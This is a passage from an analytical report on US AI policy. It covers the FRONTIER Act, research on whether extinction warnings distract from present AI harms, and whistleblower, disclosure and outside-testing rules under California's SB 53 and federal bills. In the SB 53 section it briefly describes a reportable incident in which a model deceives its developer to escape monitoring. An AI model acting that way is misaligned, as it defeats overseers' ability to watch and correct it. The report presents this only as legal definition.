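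They weren't baseless, however. Suppose a state requires chatbots to recognize a suicidal user and stop the conversation. A company might have to retrain its model to comply, and could then argue in court that the state was regulating development. In a letter ARI helped write, 203 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, predicted that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court."

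Leicht liked the draft, and he complains that ARI did not mention the draft's merits for safety in its campaign. He worries most that politicians who care about extinction but disagree with the coalition on copyright or privacy have now seen what happened to Trahan, and may decide to avoid AI policy. Trahan had herself called the 2025 moratorium "morally bankrupt."

As a remedy, he wants employees of AI companies, who will soon have fortunes to spend as the companies go public, to finance many separate safety organizations, some conservative, some friendly to the industry and some in favor of a pause. At least one of them could then accept a deal that the others hated. This would make trades easier, but it would also weaken the safety side in any negotiation, because a company that wanted a bill endorsed as safe would need to satisfy only the group that asked for least.

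### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

On July 23, Trahan and Obernolte, with two other Democrats and two other Republicans, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill drawn from the draft, instead of the draft itself. Developers' duties under the bill would depend on their size and would include independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to two committees. By September 17, Saxena (2026) had reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

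Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had softened its tone by then. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson was pleased that the sponsors had addressed some of the critics' concerns, but he still wanted changes. He objected that the new preemption clause would never expire and would take effect immediately, although the private auditors meant to replace state oversight would need years to establish themselves. He also objected that whistleblowers would have nowhere to report a violation.

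### Loyalty or a bet

ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI rejected federal rules on their own central concern, citing their partners' losses as one reason. Giving something up for another group's cause is the highest step on the scale of reciprocation. Leicht complains that safety's champions risk acting "like three labor unions in a trenchcoat," but a union would approve of that behavior.

But the safety groups gave up less than it seems by refusing the draft. Leicht concedes that it was never likely to pass. Trahan herself described it as the toughest state laws made national, so the groups mostly gave up wider reach and better enforcement for rules that already existed in three states. They also had selfish reasons to protect the power of state legislatures, where they had won their best laws.

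They may instead have been waiting for a better offer. Leicht thinks the coalition expects its position to improve, because the public cares more about AI every year. In June, Axios pointed out that if Democrats retook the House in November, they could write a stricter bill with fewer concessions on preemption. Such a bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who had set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

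Whether such a bet is wise depends on how soon the danger comes. If delay does no harm, a safety group that thinks a later law would be twice as valuable as the draft should wait only if the chance of getting that law is better than even. Someone who expects uncontrollable AI in two or three years should demand much better odds, so the advocates with the most alarming forecasts had the strongest reason to take Trahan's deal. Their refusal is easier to understand if they doubted that the draft would have prevented a catastrophe, or if they gave substantial weight to their partners' interests.

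ARI's response to the FRONTIER Act contains a little evidence for both readings. The sponsors now meant to override only state laws on catastrophic risk, which would hurt safety groups far more than artists or parents. ARI's complaint that the clause never expires therefore serves its own cause. But Carson also warned that loose drafting might override state laws that protect patients and consumers from unsafe AI. ARI kept that point even though it could have dropped it to get a deal on the rest.

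The partners who benefited were consumer groups, youth organizations and progressive campaigners, not the ethics researchers who had accused safety advocates of distracting from present harms. Gebru or Bender could reasonably ask for a harder test, such as a strong frontier AI bill that is likely to pass and would give up only other people's protections.

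## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Critics who say that talk of extinction distracts people seldom specify which people. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight biased AI, was more specific in October 2023, when she said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention." Her claim is about funders and legislators, while other critics mean newspapers or the public. Talk of extinction could distract one of these groups without distracting the others. For example, a voter who reads about rogue AI may worry no less about deepfakes, but a foundation with one AI grant to award has to choose which harm to fund work on.

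The distraction charge therefore contains four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Talk of extinction reduces | Evidence that would support the claim |
|---|---|
| public concern about present harms | people who hear about extinction care less about bias, surveillance or lost jobs than similar people who don't |
| media coverage of present harms | newspapers run fewer stories about those harms in weeks when extinction is in the news |
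| money for work on present harms | donors or agencies that used to pay for such work move their grants to catastrophic risk |
| laws against present harms | legislators drop or weaken such a law because they spent their time or votes on catastrophic risk |

All four compare the world with one in which nobody warned of extinction. Researchers can make that comparison in a survey experiment but not in a legislature, so most of the good evidence is about the public.

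### The headline experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, report the main test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples by gender and ideology and preregistered their hypotheses, committing to them before collecting the data.

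They split the participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short lead texts, which presented AI to one group as a threat to humanity's existence, to another as a source of immediate harm, and to the third as a benefit. The fourth group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ between groups. Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. In the second, they rated how likely the outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third study included all of these questions.

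The extinction headlines did make people take extinction more seriously. On a five-point scale, they raised AI's perceived capability of causing existential harm by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The distraction charge predicts that ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. The effects of the extinction headlines on those ratings were as follows, with adjusted P values in brackets:

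| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

A P value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs upward because they were testing 69 hypotheses, and some would have looked true by chance.

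Five of the six effects are increases. The exception, and the one critics should care about, is from the second study, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. The drop was about 5 percent of the length of the scale and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not recur in the third study, whose result is compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. But the third study wasn't an exact repeat, because it included no Britons and each participant rated every statement instead of one chosen at random.

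The article's title is therefore a little stronger than its results. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write only that they found no consistent evidence of systematic distraction. Hoes was also careful in the University of Zurich's press release (2025), saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Some safety advocates have drawn a stronger conclusion from the finding. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true." But the participants read five headlines once, whereas the critics are complaining about years of coverage. The ratings also don't measure priorities, since someone can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten and still have time to volunteer for only one cause. In their earlier studies, Hoes and Gilardi collected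 rankings and petition signatures, which come closer to measuring priorities, but their article tests the charge only on the three ratings.

The experiments also leave out editors, foundation officers and legislators, who decide what the public reads, which projects get money and which bills get a vote. They work with fixed pages, budgets and calendars, so an editor who prints a story about extinction may drop one about welfare software. A recent review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), takes the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

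A much smaller experiment also found no distraction. A student on an AI safety course asked 82 people about both AI safety and AI bias, and varied which came first. Those asked about safety first showed no less concern about bias, whether measured by how significant they thought it was, their support for policies against it, or their willingness to fund research on it. Their support for policies against bias was higher, with a standardized effect of 0.23. Starting with bias had no significant effect on views about safety.

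That increase may well be due to chance. Three measures and two orders make six comparisons, so even if none of the effects were real, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one would look significant. With groups of about 40 people, the study could also have missed a moderate distraction effect. The correlation of 0.28 between the two concerns may be more useful. People who worried more about one tended to worry more about the other, which one would not expect if each person had a fixed amount of worry about AI.

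### What people worry about

Talk of extinction can only distract people who think about extinction, and for a long time few people did. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants the public to demand AI regulation. The poll covered about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a concern. When asked about AI in particular, 60 percent worried about its effect on human relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs.

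About 60 percent of people in various polls, including Seismic's, say they are concerned about losing control of AI, but they don't seem to do much about it. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the first AI safety summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

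That October, Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative. They showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from eighteen on six themes, and asked for the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last, but those about inequality also did poorly. If AI ethics researchers are struggling to interest the public in unequal treatment, concerns about jobs and children may compete for that interest more than concerns about extinction do.

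Trippenbach and colleagues, who write as members of the safety community, advise it to campaign on jobs and children. This would shift attention toward present harms, but a critic might call it co-optation because the aim is still to reduce catastrophic risk.

Longer trends also give little sign of distraction. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. ChatGPT spread and both open letters came out during those months, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the rise. The share has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since, while worry about jobs has grown. In June 2026, Pew found that 71 percent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 64 percent two years earlier. Gallup (2026) recorded a rise from 73 to 79 percent in one year on a similar question.

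### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon's warning and the executives' call for a slowdown led to widespread news coverage of extinction risk. If fear of extinction pushes out other fears about AI, the effect should have been visible in those weeks.

The best comparison is a question that Quinnipiac University asked before and after. In March, 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). At the end of September the figure was 53 percent, which Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls "little changed." By then, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked to choose, 52 percent worried more about humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent about AI agents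 acting on their own.

Other polls from that autumn are consistent with this. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), Americans surveyed by Chapman University feared AI's effects on politics or the economy more than climate change. AI may be drawing attention away from other causes, as some critics of the extinction statement predicted in 2023, but a single ranking can't show this because fear of climate change may not have fallen.

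YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with that worry has risen from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent now, while the share of conservatives barely moved, from 45 to 44 percent. Liberals are probably the most receptive audience for research on discrimination, so any distraction should be easiest to find among them. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll taken between September 18 and 21. That suggests worry has grown generally on the left, but the question did not distinguish between risks.

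Quinnipiac's question about daily life is also too broad to settle the matter. Worry about biased lending software could have fallen while worry about layoffs rose, leaving the total unchanged. A better test would be to ask people an identically worded question about discrimination by AI before and after a wave of news about AI extinction risk.

The evidence on the first of the four claims is mostly against the critics. Warnings of extinction have not made the public noticeably less worried about AI's other harms, with one near-significant result in the opposite direction. The effect of hearing such warnings for years is unknown, and so is the effect on concern about bias in particular.

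### Newspapers and searches

The claim about media coverage rests more on assertion than on counts. *WHO and artificial intelligence* states that academic and public debate largely reproduces "strong" narratives about AI, and notes that critics accuse these narratives of distracting from current harms. But the paper gives no count there, and its category of strong narratives includes any account of AI as a powerful transformative force, so an article on mass unemployment could qualify. Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2023 analysis of British headlines as evidence that alarmist coverage often takes up existential themes. That analysis may show that newspapers print such stories, but it does not show that they print fewer stories about anything else.

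The critics also got coverage because of the extinction story. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." A week later, *The Washington Post* quoted critics who thought the claims about AI sounded "closer to a religion than research." Both publications covered the argument for focusing on present harms, but some of that coverage was about whether to discuss extinction at all.

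Late in 2023, an AI governance researcher who leaned toward the safety camp looked for signs of diversion in Google searches, Twitter followers, grants, policy, and the history of environmentalism. The first two are rough substitutes for a count of news stories. Searches for "AI ethics" were one standard deviation higher after the spring of 2023 than in the months between ChatGPT's launch and the pause letter. (A standard deviation measures how much a series usually varies.) Searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by half a standard deviation and those for the AI Now Institute by 0.9. Searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell by half a standard deviation and those for Emily Bender by 0.1.

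These comparisons have no control group. ChatGPT had made people curious about everything to do with AI, and nobody can observe what would have happened in 2023 without the letters. Searches for "AI ethics" might have risen twice as much if nobody had mentioned extinction.

The researcher tried to address this with a statistical model that separated interest in existential risk from interest in AI generally. For ten of the fourteen topics, interest in existential risk had no effect distinguishable from zero. It seemed to increase searches for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, and to reduce searches for copyright, which the researcher acknowledged as a possible exception. It also seemed to reduce searches for "AI ethics" by 0.1 standard deviations. That decrease is tiny, but it matters because the phrase is the name of the field whose members say it is losing attention. The model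 also assumes that nothing except general interest in AI affects both kinds of search. A single congressional hearing that covered both bias and extinction would violate that assumption, as the researcher more or less conceded.

On Twitter, the critics gained followers faster during and after the spring of 2023 than before. Meredith Whittaker, Arvind Narayanan and Bender all had sudden jumps. But the new followers didn't necessarily learn more about present harms. For example, someone who began following Bender for her views on doom may have learned little about biased software.

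The fifth comparison, with environmentalism, is weak evidence for either side. Campaigners against local pollution seldom accuse climate campaigners of distracting people from it, but the researcher thought this was because most environmentalists care about both. In AI, many people who care about present harms don't believe in the future ones.

The claim about media coverage remains untested, though it would not be hard to test. Hinton's departure from Google and Coxon's resignation have known dates, so someone could count the stories about facial recognition, hiring software and welfare algorithms that the same newspapers ran in the weeks before and after each event.

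### Money

Grants are easier to trace than attention, so the governance researcher listed awards by the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major funders of AI ethics. In 2021 Ford gave Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1 million over three years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, raising the annual amount from about $330,000 to $550,000. Ford's support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. On November 1, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms, though they did not say over what period.

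If talk of extinction had immediately reduced these budgets, the grants would probably not have grown. However, foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have been under way before the letters appeared. The list is also short, and it includes no MacArthur grant to DAIR after the $1 million it received in 2021. There is again no control group to separate the effect of extinction talk from that of ChatGPT, whose popularity gave foundations a reason to spend more on AI regardless.

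Whether safety research takes money from ethics research also depends on what the funder would otherwise have paid for. A longtermist donor who funds work on rogue AI would probably have spent the money on preventing pandemics if AI had seemed harmless, so the Algorithmic Justice League probably loses nothing by that choice. Diversion is more likely among funders that would plausibly pay for either kind of work, such as public research agencies, universities and the AI companies themselves. The companies are the most suggestive case because of the cuts to "trust and safety" teams that Lazar and Nelson noted in 2023, but someone would still have to show that spending on AI safety research led to the cuts.

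Talented people are as scarce as money, and a graduate student who might have studied discrimination may choose alignment because it has more fellowships. A list of grants to ethics organizations would never show that loss.

Two large foundations kept funding AI ethics in the first months. Researchers have largely not examined whether public agencies, universities or companies moved money away from it.

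### Legislative time

The charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is most plausible for legislation, because a legislature has limited time. A bill on catastrophes and a bill on deepfakes compete for a vote, though neither has displaced the other if both are still pending.

The first evidence from 2023 was mixed. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as severe risks, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive." Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on workers' rights, deepfakes, election interference and other present problems. But introducing a bill takes little effort, so these bills are better evidence of what legislators wanted to be seen doing than of how they used their time. At the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four roundtables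 on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organizers said that existing international and domestic processes were better suited to bias and misinformation, but this division of labor is reasonable only if those processes then give these problems enough attention.

Some legislators have accepted the critics' warning. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The near-term security risks it mentions are cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. The paper argues that a focus on immediate harms also fails to adequately describe the dangers for the global South. Legislators who dismiss extinction risk won't necessarily turn to the harms that ethics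 researchers study.

The clearest documented trade is Trahan and Obernolte's draft of June 2026, which would have added protection against catastrophe but limited the states' power to make developers address bias. If Congress had passed it, the critics could have cited it as an example of their concern. Yet the AI companies would have wanted a single set of federal rules even if nobody feared extinction, and the sponsors dropped the limits on the states from the FRONTIER Act.

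The claim about legislation is therefore possible but unproven. Supporting it would require an example of a bill on present harms that failed because legislators gave its time or votes to catastrophic risk. So far, only one case comes close.

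## Do both camps want the same laws? Transparency, whistleblowers and researcher access

If a single law served both camps, they would not have to compete for a legislature's time. People who hope for such laws usually suggest making AI companies disclose more, protecting employees who speak up, and letting outsiders test the companies' systems. Both camps support all three in principle, but they start to disagree when a bill has to define which harms count, which companies it covers and who may read the results.

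### Disclosure of what, and to whom

A disclosure rule helps people outside a company catch problems that the company has missed or would rather hide. AI ethics researchers want companies to disclose information about training data, tests for bias, and the pay and conditions of the workers who label data. An illustrator could then find out whether a developer had used her drawings, and a rejected job applicant could begin to build a discrimination case. Most of this information has to be public to be of much use, because the people the systems have harmed are the ones who need it.

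Safety advocates want to know how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, what results would make it hold a model back, and how it would notice that it was losing control of one. Disclosing some of this to the government alone may be enough. Publishing a detailed account of how a model helped someone make a pathogen would be dangerous, whereas publishing a hiring tool's error rates by race would only embarrass the company.

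California has laws addressing both present harms and catastrophic risks. The official digest in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) describes one law that requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, and another that requires the state to keep an inventory of the high-risk automated decision systems its agencies use. SB 53 itself, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, addresses catastrophic risks. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

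SB 53 covers developers that use more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model. It puts the heaviest duties on those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. In January 2026, the legal think tank behind LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could name only two companies that had publicly crossed the computing threshold, OpenAI and xAI, and of those only OpenAI had the revenue. A company above both thresholds must:

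- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it;
- publish, with each new frontier model, a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

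Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue threshold for all these duties to apply. Only the attorney general can sue for it.

The definition of catastrophic risk determines whom the law helps. The law uses the same threshold as Trahan and Obernolte's draft: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The health-care algorithm that shortchanged Black patients would not have counted, however many people it harmed, because it did none of these things.

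SB 53 also lets each company choose the level at which a model's abilities count as dangerous. The state can punish a company for breaking its own plan, so a company can lower its risk of punishment by promising less. SB 53 thus writes into law the self-set thresholds that Heidy Khlaaf objects to.

One clause could serve both camps, perhaps more than its drafters intended. It bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless they do so reasonably and in good faith. Safety advocates would want the attorney general to use it against a company that hid a danger. But the wording does not distinguish between hiding a danger and inventing one, so in principle it also covers an executive who exaggerates a model's powers to sell it, as Gebru accuses the companies of doing.

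On incident reporting, by contrast, the safety camp's definition fairly clearly prevailed. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents, but a family that wrongly lost its welfare benefits couldn't report that, because almost every reportable incident involves death, injury or catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. The July attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it would probably count only if it met that description. The public can't read the reports, since the law exempts them from public-records requests, but the state will produce an anonymized summary each year from January 2027.

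### Who backed SB 53 and what they lost

The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) names three sponsors: the youth group Encode, the safety group Secure AI Project, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality. Counting the sponsors, it lists 48 supporters, including FLI, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the state's labor federation, the service workers' union SEIU, Oakland Privacy, TechEquity Action and Common Sense Media. All eight listed opponents are business groups.

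This coalition is broader than the quarrel of 2023 would suggest, though DAIR, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League are not on the list. The Secure AI Project and a coalition of technology equity groups also signed a joint argument for the bill. They wrote mostly about the safety camp's concerns (AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control) and assured legislators that the new duties were "minimal" compared with what large companies already did voluntarily.

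The equity groups' own concerns are clearest in CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and startups that cannot afford to rent computing power. SB 53 creates a 14-member consortium to design it, with three seats for labor organizations and three for stakeholders such as ethicists and consumer advocates. The consortium and the cluster both depend on funding from the legislature.

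The bill was weakened after some supporters had endorsed it. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the final version cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, let companies redact trade secrets and dropped third-party audits. Amendments in early September also narrowed whistleblower protections. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft partly for its whistleblower rules, said the result was "nowhere near good enough" if California never passed another AI safety law. The Signals Network, which represents tech whistleblowers, was also concerned.

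These cuts did not favor one camp over the other. An auditor can check a company's claims about bias as well as bioweapons, and safety advocates had wanted audits since the pause letter. Yet Sunny Gandhi of Encode defended the narrower whistleblower rules. He said the companies feared for their trade secrets, and that if too many people had protection, some would use it unfairly. The disagreement was within the coalition of sponsors and supporters, over whether to settle for less.

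### What a worker may report

An AI company's employees may be the first to notice a danger, but they can lose their jobs or shares, or be sued, for speaking up. Whistleblower laws forbid this kind of retaliation, but many protect only people who report a violation of law. Such laws are more useful to an employee who has found illegal discrimination than to one who thinks a model is escaping human control, because there may be no law against that.

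The gap affects the ethics camp too. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell both lost their jobs at Google, and the kind of language model they criticized in "Stochastic Parrots" was legal to build.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Six signed anonymously. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

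- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or to take away shares in return for such criticism;
- to set up an anonymous channel to the board, to regulators and to an independent organization;
- to support a culture in which employees can raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against employees who go public with confidential information after other channels have failed.

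The risks described in the letter ranged from "the further entrenchment of existing inequalities" to human extinction, so an engineer worried about bias could have used all four commitments. But the letter was only a request to companies, and its three endorsers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, are all known for warning about AI escaping control.

The letter's signers admitted that they were "not the first to encounter or speak about these issues" but did not say who had been. They could easily have named Gebru and Mitchell, who had left Google more than three years earlier in one of the best-known disputes of this kind. Nothing in the letter suggests that its organizers consulted either of them. A Senate hearing brought the two groups together in September 2024, when Mitchell testified alongside Saunders. The two had different fears about AI but much the same complaint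 about employers. According to the San Francisco Public Press, Mitchell described whistleblowing as "you and you alone against a company making a ton of money." Saunders described agreements that threatened departing employees with the loss of their shares.

SB 53 turned part of the Right to Warn into law. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees, or silencing them by contract, when they report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior with the power to act. The law covers warnings of a catastrophe that has not happened yet, contrary to a San Francisco Public Press report that it protects almost nobody until harm has occurred.

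The more serious limits are on who is protected and for which warnings. This protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents," and LawAI thinks courts may have to decide which employees that includes. Contractors are left out, although companies often hire them to look for flaws. A warning about a risk of 40 deaths would fall below the threshold. Any employee can still report a violation of SB 53 or another law under California's general whistleblower statute. The fine for retaliation under that statute is at most $10,000, but a whistleblower can also sue for damages.

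Commentators on labor and technology policy gave SB 53 mixed reviews. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomed the law's secure reporting channels and the duty to post notices of workers' rights. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* calls the law a step in the right direction that does not go far enough.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover far more. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* protects current and former employees and contractors who report any of the following:

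- a violation of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal an advanced AI system.

The bill has no threshold for deaths, damage or computing power. Someone who discovered the flaw in the health-care algorithm could probably have reported it as a danger to public health, and possibly as a violation of civil rights law. Someone who knew in advance that OpenAI's test environment was insecure could have reported that too. A worker who won a retaliation case would get the job back and twice the lost pay.

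Gaps that remain in the bill's wording hurt the two camps differently. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that a worker who reports a danger must also show that the company responded badly, so the company could defend itself by citing a cosmetic response. This mainly harms people who report dangers that no law forbids, as many safety researchers would. The bill also doesn't cover violations of state law. That matters to safety advocates because of SB 53, but it may matter more to ethics researchers, who have looked to states such as Colorado for rules on AI discrimination.

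SB 53 is stronger than the federal bill on secrecy agreements. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the federal bill would stop a company from enforcing a secrecy agreement against a whistleblower, but not from asking employees to sign one. Such agreements frighten employees who don't know that no court would enforce them. SB 53 forbids companies to enter into them with the employees it covers. Neither measure settles whether taking back an employee's shares is illegal retaliation.

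Congress had not passed the bill by mid-October 2026, when the National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for it. Twenty-two whistleblower and AI groups had backed it in a letter, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. The House version came from Jay Obernolte, who has also led the effort to override state AI laws, so support for whistleblowers is a weak guide to a legislator's position on the rest of AI policy.

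New York's general whistleblower law already suits both camps. It protects workers who reasonably believe that an employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether the danger is considered a safety issue or an ethics issue. LawAI notes that serious harm to one person can be enough. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the state's attorney general urged people at AI companies to report unsafe as well as illegal practices through a confidential portal.

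### Testing from outside

Disclosure and whistleblowing depend on someone inside the company knowing about a problem, but outside researchers can find problems that nobody inside has looked for. Gebru and Joy Buolamwini did this in 2018 when they tested commercial facial-analysis software and found that it made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

Testing a chatbot carries legal risk. To find out whether a model will write slurs or explain how to make a nerve agent, a researcher has to ask it to, which the company's terms of service may forbid. The company can close the researcher's account, and a researcher who opens another one to finish the work might be sued for breach of contract, or even for unauthorized access under anti-hacking law. Even if the company never sues, the risk gives a graduate student without a lawyer good reason to choose another topic.

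In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues, including Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, proposed that AI companies offer researchers a safe harbor, an advance commitment not to sue them or suspend their accounts if they test systems in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Because a company might label researchers abusers when their findings embarrassed it, Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies such as universities could help decide who qualified. In a 2025 sequel, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and a larger group also proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and a center that would pass the reports on to other developers whose models might have the same flaws.

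A company's voluntary promise removes only the threat from that company, which could withdraw the promise, and it can't bind a prosecutor. A law could bind all companies and prosecutors. Safety advocates and skeptics have already agreed on the principle, since legal protection for outside researchers was one of the points that Kapoor and Narayanan shared with the *AI 2027* team.

The camps differ over which researchers need help most. Safety evaluators often work on unreleased models under an agreement with the developer, and can lose access if they find something inconvenient. Ethics researchers more often study products already in use, with ordinary accounts and no agreement beyond the terms of service. Gitau and colleagues propose extending the federal bill to people who receive access to a nonpublic system or safety information "under a written agreement." That would help an evaluator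 who saw a lab misreport test results, but not a journalist who found racial bias in a chatbot anyone can use. A month later, Sayidali and colleagues, who include three of the same people, describe the wider problem and want to protect unpaid academics too.

SB 53 does little for either kind of researcher. It requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to give any evaluator access, and it doesn't protect evaluators if a developer punishes them for what they find.

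### The California report

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* comes closest to a program for both camps. Newsom commissioned it when he vetoed SB 1047, and a group led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar published the final version in June 2025. The group described growing evidence for the risks of hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but also wanted companies to be open about how they acquire training data and how their models affect people after release.

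Their recommendations were mostly about procedure. They favored public information about risks and the steps companies take against them, a system for mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, and safe harbors for outside evaluators. According to the San Francisco Public Press, they thought protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees would bring "stronger accountability benefits."

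LawAI's comment on the draft, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), noted that California employees could already report violations of law. A new statute would therefore be largely redundant unless it also protected, for example, people who report dangers to public health or safety in good faith. The distinction LawAI pressed for, between dangers and violations of law, would have helped both camps, since such a rule need not mention extinction or discrimination.

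The report could serve both camps because, like Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements, it did not have to rank the harms. Wiener had to rank them in SB 53, since a company that can be fined for not reporting an incident needs to know what counts as one. He applied many of the report's mechanisms to catastrophes. SB 53 does not prevent California from applying the same mechanisms to hiring software or welfare systems in another law, and a safety group that wanted to return the unions' and equity groups' support could lobby for one.

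The following table sorts the main provisions by whose concerns they serve.

| Provision | Where it stands | Whom it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk plans | Law in California (SB 53) | Safety |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Law in California (SB 53) | Safety, though the definition is narrow |
| Protection for safety staff who warn of a catastrophe | Law in California (SB 53) | Safety |
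| Documentation of training data | Law in California | Mainly ethics; safety where the data contain hazardous material |
| Inventory of high-risk decision systems in state agencies | Law in California | Ethics |
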